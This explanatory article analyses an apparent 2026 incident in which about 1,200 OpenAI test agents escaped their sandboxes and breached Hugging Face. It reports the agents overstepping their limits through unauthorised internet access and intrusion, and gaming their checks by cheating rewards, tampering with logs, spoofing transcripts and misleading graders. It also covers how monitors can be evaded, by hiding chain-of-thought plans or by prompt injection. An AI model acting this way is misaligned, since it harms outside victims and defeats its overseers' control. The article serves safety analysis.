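For the comparison, the researchers also had to add an output description to every tool, because the planning model has to write code for handling a tool's output before seeing any. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* treats this as a modest job that developers do once. A request such as "do whatever my accountant asks in her email" is a harder problem, because the right plan depends on text that the planning model isn't allowed to read.

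### Twelve hundred agents at OpenAI

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full ability. It relied on *sandboxes*, isolated environments meant to keep agents away from the internet and from OpenAI's own systems.

According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, an unreleased research model was responsible for much of the activity, and the agents were looking online for solutions to the test. Nobody had asked them to attack anyone. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, also investigated. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were involved, all in separate sandboxes. noze's *The METR investigation into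 the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* adds that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that 700 joined the attack. These figures cover only 7 to 13 July, the week OpenAI asked the two organisations to examine, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their review therefore doesn't test OpenAI's account of the weeks before or of the detection afterwards.

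The table gives the main dates from OpenAI's report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission; around this time an internal team notices such activity |
| 27 June | A security alarm goes off; on-call staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After a second alarm, responders find that agents have taken over a shared internal service, and shut it down |
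| 7 July | Security tests resume on a rebuilt service |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | An alarm at OpenAI reveals unusual activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion, tells Hugging Face and begins containment |
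| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

The containment claim was false because the sandboxes, though separate, all relied on one shared service for software packages. That service was therefore part of every sandbox's trusted base. Counting the sandboxes would not have revealed this.

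The risk also grows with the number of agents. If each of 1,200 agents independently has a one in 1,000 chance of trying to escape, the chance that at least one tries is about 70 per cent. In July, an agent that found something useful could also pass it to the others. A designer should therefore treat all the copies of a model as one attacker, and design the system to tolerate every copy misbehaving at once.

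OpenAI found in later tests that the instructions and software it uses in its products can reduce attacks on infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. As a rough illustration, a hundredfold reduction in the 700 agents that joined the attack would leave seven, and containment would still have to work against them.

### Alarms that didn't stop the test

The detection claim failed because detection was too slow. The agents went from the internet to Hugging Face's production systems in about three days, while OpenAI took 11 days to notice and began containment on the twelfth day.

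Even this figure overstates how well the alarms worked. Activity inside OpenAI's own network triggered the 19 July alarm, and at first nobody connected it with Hugging Face. Responders made the connection the next day, when they found credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced after detecting the theft on its own. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have learned of the attack only from Hugging Face.

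Earlier alarms had worked, but the response was too weak. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI says the people in charge of incident response didn't know at the time how significant the agents' communication was.

The repairs of early July show a problem with recovery that ordinary servers don't have. OpenAI rebuilt the shared service and blocked the known routes, yet agents were on the internet again within three days. OpenAI had trained the research model behind those agents during the weeks when unauthorised communication and internet access were possible. Its investigators later found that cheating had become more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident, and that training had rewarded at least one such cheat. These findings are a good reason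 not to treat a restart as a clean recovery, though they don't prove that the model learned to escape in training. A clean copy of such a model has to predate the faulty training, and using it means losing whatever else the model has learned since.

The faults can also spread to other models if developers use one model to produce training data for another or to grade it. OpenAI stopped training and running the research model and those derived from it on 25 July. It had reported that all work with that model family was shut down by 23 July, but found another version still in use on 29 July, so its inventory had been incomplete.

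### Thirty minutes to prove a false alarm

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the first remedies. OpenAI paused one kind of training on the latest models it meant to release for two weeks, and isolated untrusted code more tightly. It also began monitoring more of the work in which models use tools, which adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the monitored work.

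The monitoring system is now meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. If they can't show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. This reverses the burden of proof from 27 June, when the test continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. But some false alarms will interrupt expensive training, which gives staff a reason to dismiss alerts quickly.

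OpenAI says that the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. If the alert and the decision had taken an hour, the team would still have had ample time. But the designers already knew what the monitoring had to find, so this is weaker evidence than a secret trial with behaviour they had never seen would be.

Containment failed again within weeks when a research model in training got limited internet access on 20 September despite network restrictions, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a control that stops further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order. The control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams don't each have to write their own. It would not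 have helped on 27 June because nobody gave the order to stop.

### Ten days or several months

The public learned of OpenAI's part in the intrusion ten days after the attack on Hugging Face began. Anthropic took much longer to disclose its own cases. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that the company disclosed the intrusions on 30 July and that the tests in which they happened went back to April, a delay of about three months or more for the earliest tests. The Indian Express reported in *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* that Meta and Moonshot AI also reported incidents months after they happened.

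These delays include both the time a company takes to notice an intrusion and the time it then takes to tell anyone. Better detection shortens the first, but even if a company notices early, its victims can't replace stolen credentials while it stays silent.

OpenAI wasn't always quick to disclose incidents either. Hugging Face had already made the attack public in July, and The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after others had revealed them. On 16 September, OpenAI published six more cases, the earliest from October 2025, along with a framework for future disclosures. It warned that they don't show how often such behaviour occurs, so there is still no rate for estimating the chance of an unlisted compromise.

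### A safety case before training continues

A *safety case* is an assurance case for the claim that a system is acceptably safe to deploy (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation earlier, before continuing any *reinforcement learning* of a frontier model, the stage in which a model learns by earning rewards for completed tasks. The July incident supports requiring it earlier, because the model mainly responsible was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

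OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", and doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* sets out what the guidelines ask for:

- *Alignment training*, which aims to make a model act as its developers intend. Developers should clean up the training tasks so that cheating doesn't earn rewards, and set limits on how often a model may recognise that it is being tested.
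- *Containment*. Developers should repeatedly attack their own sandboxes with versions of the model in training, and test every service the model could touch.
- *Monitoring*. A live system should catch nearly all misbehaviour and automatically pause a run before it does harm. Records of the agents' activity should go into storage that nobody can alter.

Greenblatt reports that the agents tried to tamper with logs in July. Unalterable records would address this problem. According to noze, 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed.

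IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that the guidelines also call for several senior managers to review each case, with any one of them able to veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically. The managers in charge of training should answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. All these reviewers work for the company that wants to train the model, so their vetoes are less independent than one might expect from a group this size.

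Alignment training supports a claim about prevention, while containment and monitoring support the conditional claim about what happens if prevention fails. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says that the company now uses safety cases and can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. The company therefore depends more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, and considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access.

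Once OpenAI's employees or customers use the model, it needs access to their files and often to the internet. OpenAI then relies more on alignment and on controls around the model, so the argument depends more on prevention while the possible damage grows. A customer can still bound the damage by limiting the model's tools, as in CaMeL, but each limit also reduces the work the model can do.

Alignment tests can be useful even if they don't support a bound on the damage a model could do. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, describes how OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that it deceived more than its predecessor and tended to exceed its authority. But tests find only the faults their designers look for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when employees made limited use of a model built for long tasks,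 they found failures the company's tests had missed.

A developer could make the containment guideline testable by stating that if every agent in a run tries to escape, none will reach an outside machine, and staff will stop the run within an hour. Testers could refute that claim with a single counterexample. In its report on the July incident, OpenAI promises "minimal, if any" paths out of a compromised cluster, which is a sensible aim but doesn't commit the company to a limit.

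### Safeguards that fail together

OpenAI's report calls for controls that are independent of one another. Alignment training, containment and monitoring are not independent if a single fault can defeat several of them, even though they look like different layers. One password that opens every layer of a system creates the same problem.

Alignment tests and monitoring can fail together because both depend on what a model reveals. Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they act. A monitor can catch a model that writes down a plan to cheat, but has much less evidence if the model leaves the plan out. The omission also makes the model look more honest in an alignment test. Training that penalises the written plan can cause this fault, since the model may learn to hide the plan and still cheat. OpenAI's guidelines therefore say that automated graders shouldn't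 see the chain of thought. Both safeguards can also fail if a model recognises tests and behaves well in both the alignment tests and trials of the monitor.

The monitor may itself be an AI model. If it comes from the same family as the agents, it may share their blind spots. It also has to read text the agents wrote, so they could try prompt injection on it. OpenAI reports that models in the July tests tried to mislead the program that judged their answers. A developer can reduce these risks by using monitors from different families and by counting network connections with ordinary software that doesn't read the agents' text.

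Containment has less in common with the other two, because a model can't use a network connection that doesn't exist, whatever it intends or writes. But OpenAI tests its containment with teams of its own strongest models. The next model may easily find a gap that today's models can't, so the tests support a claim about today's models, and the developer has to repeat them for each more capable version. A model might also find a gap and not report it. Human testers or another company's models would be a useful check, as would planting a known gap to see whether the models report it.

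Greater capability can weaken every safeguard at once, since a more capable model may be better at finding software flaws, recognising tests and hiding its plans. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that developers show they have adequate safeguards before each new threshold of capability, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggests setting common benchmarks using perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity could help developers agree on when a model has reached a threshold, but to find out whether they can monitor that model, they would have to make copies of it misbehave in ways the monitor's designers haven't seen and count how many of those copies the monitor catches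 in time.
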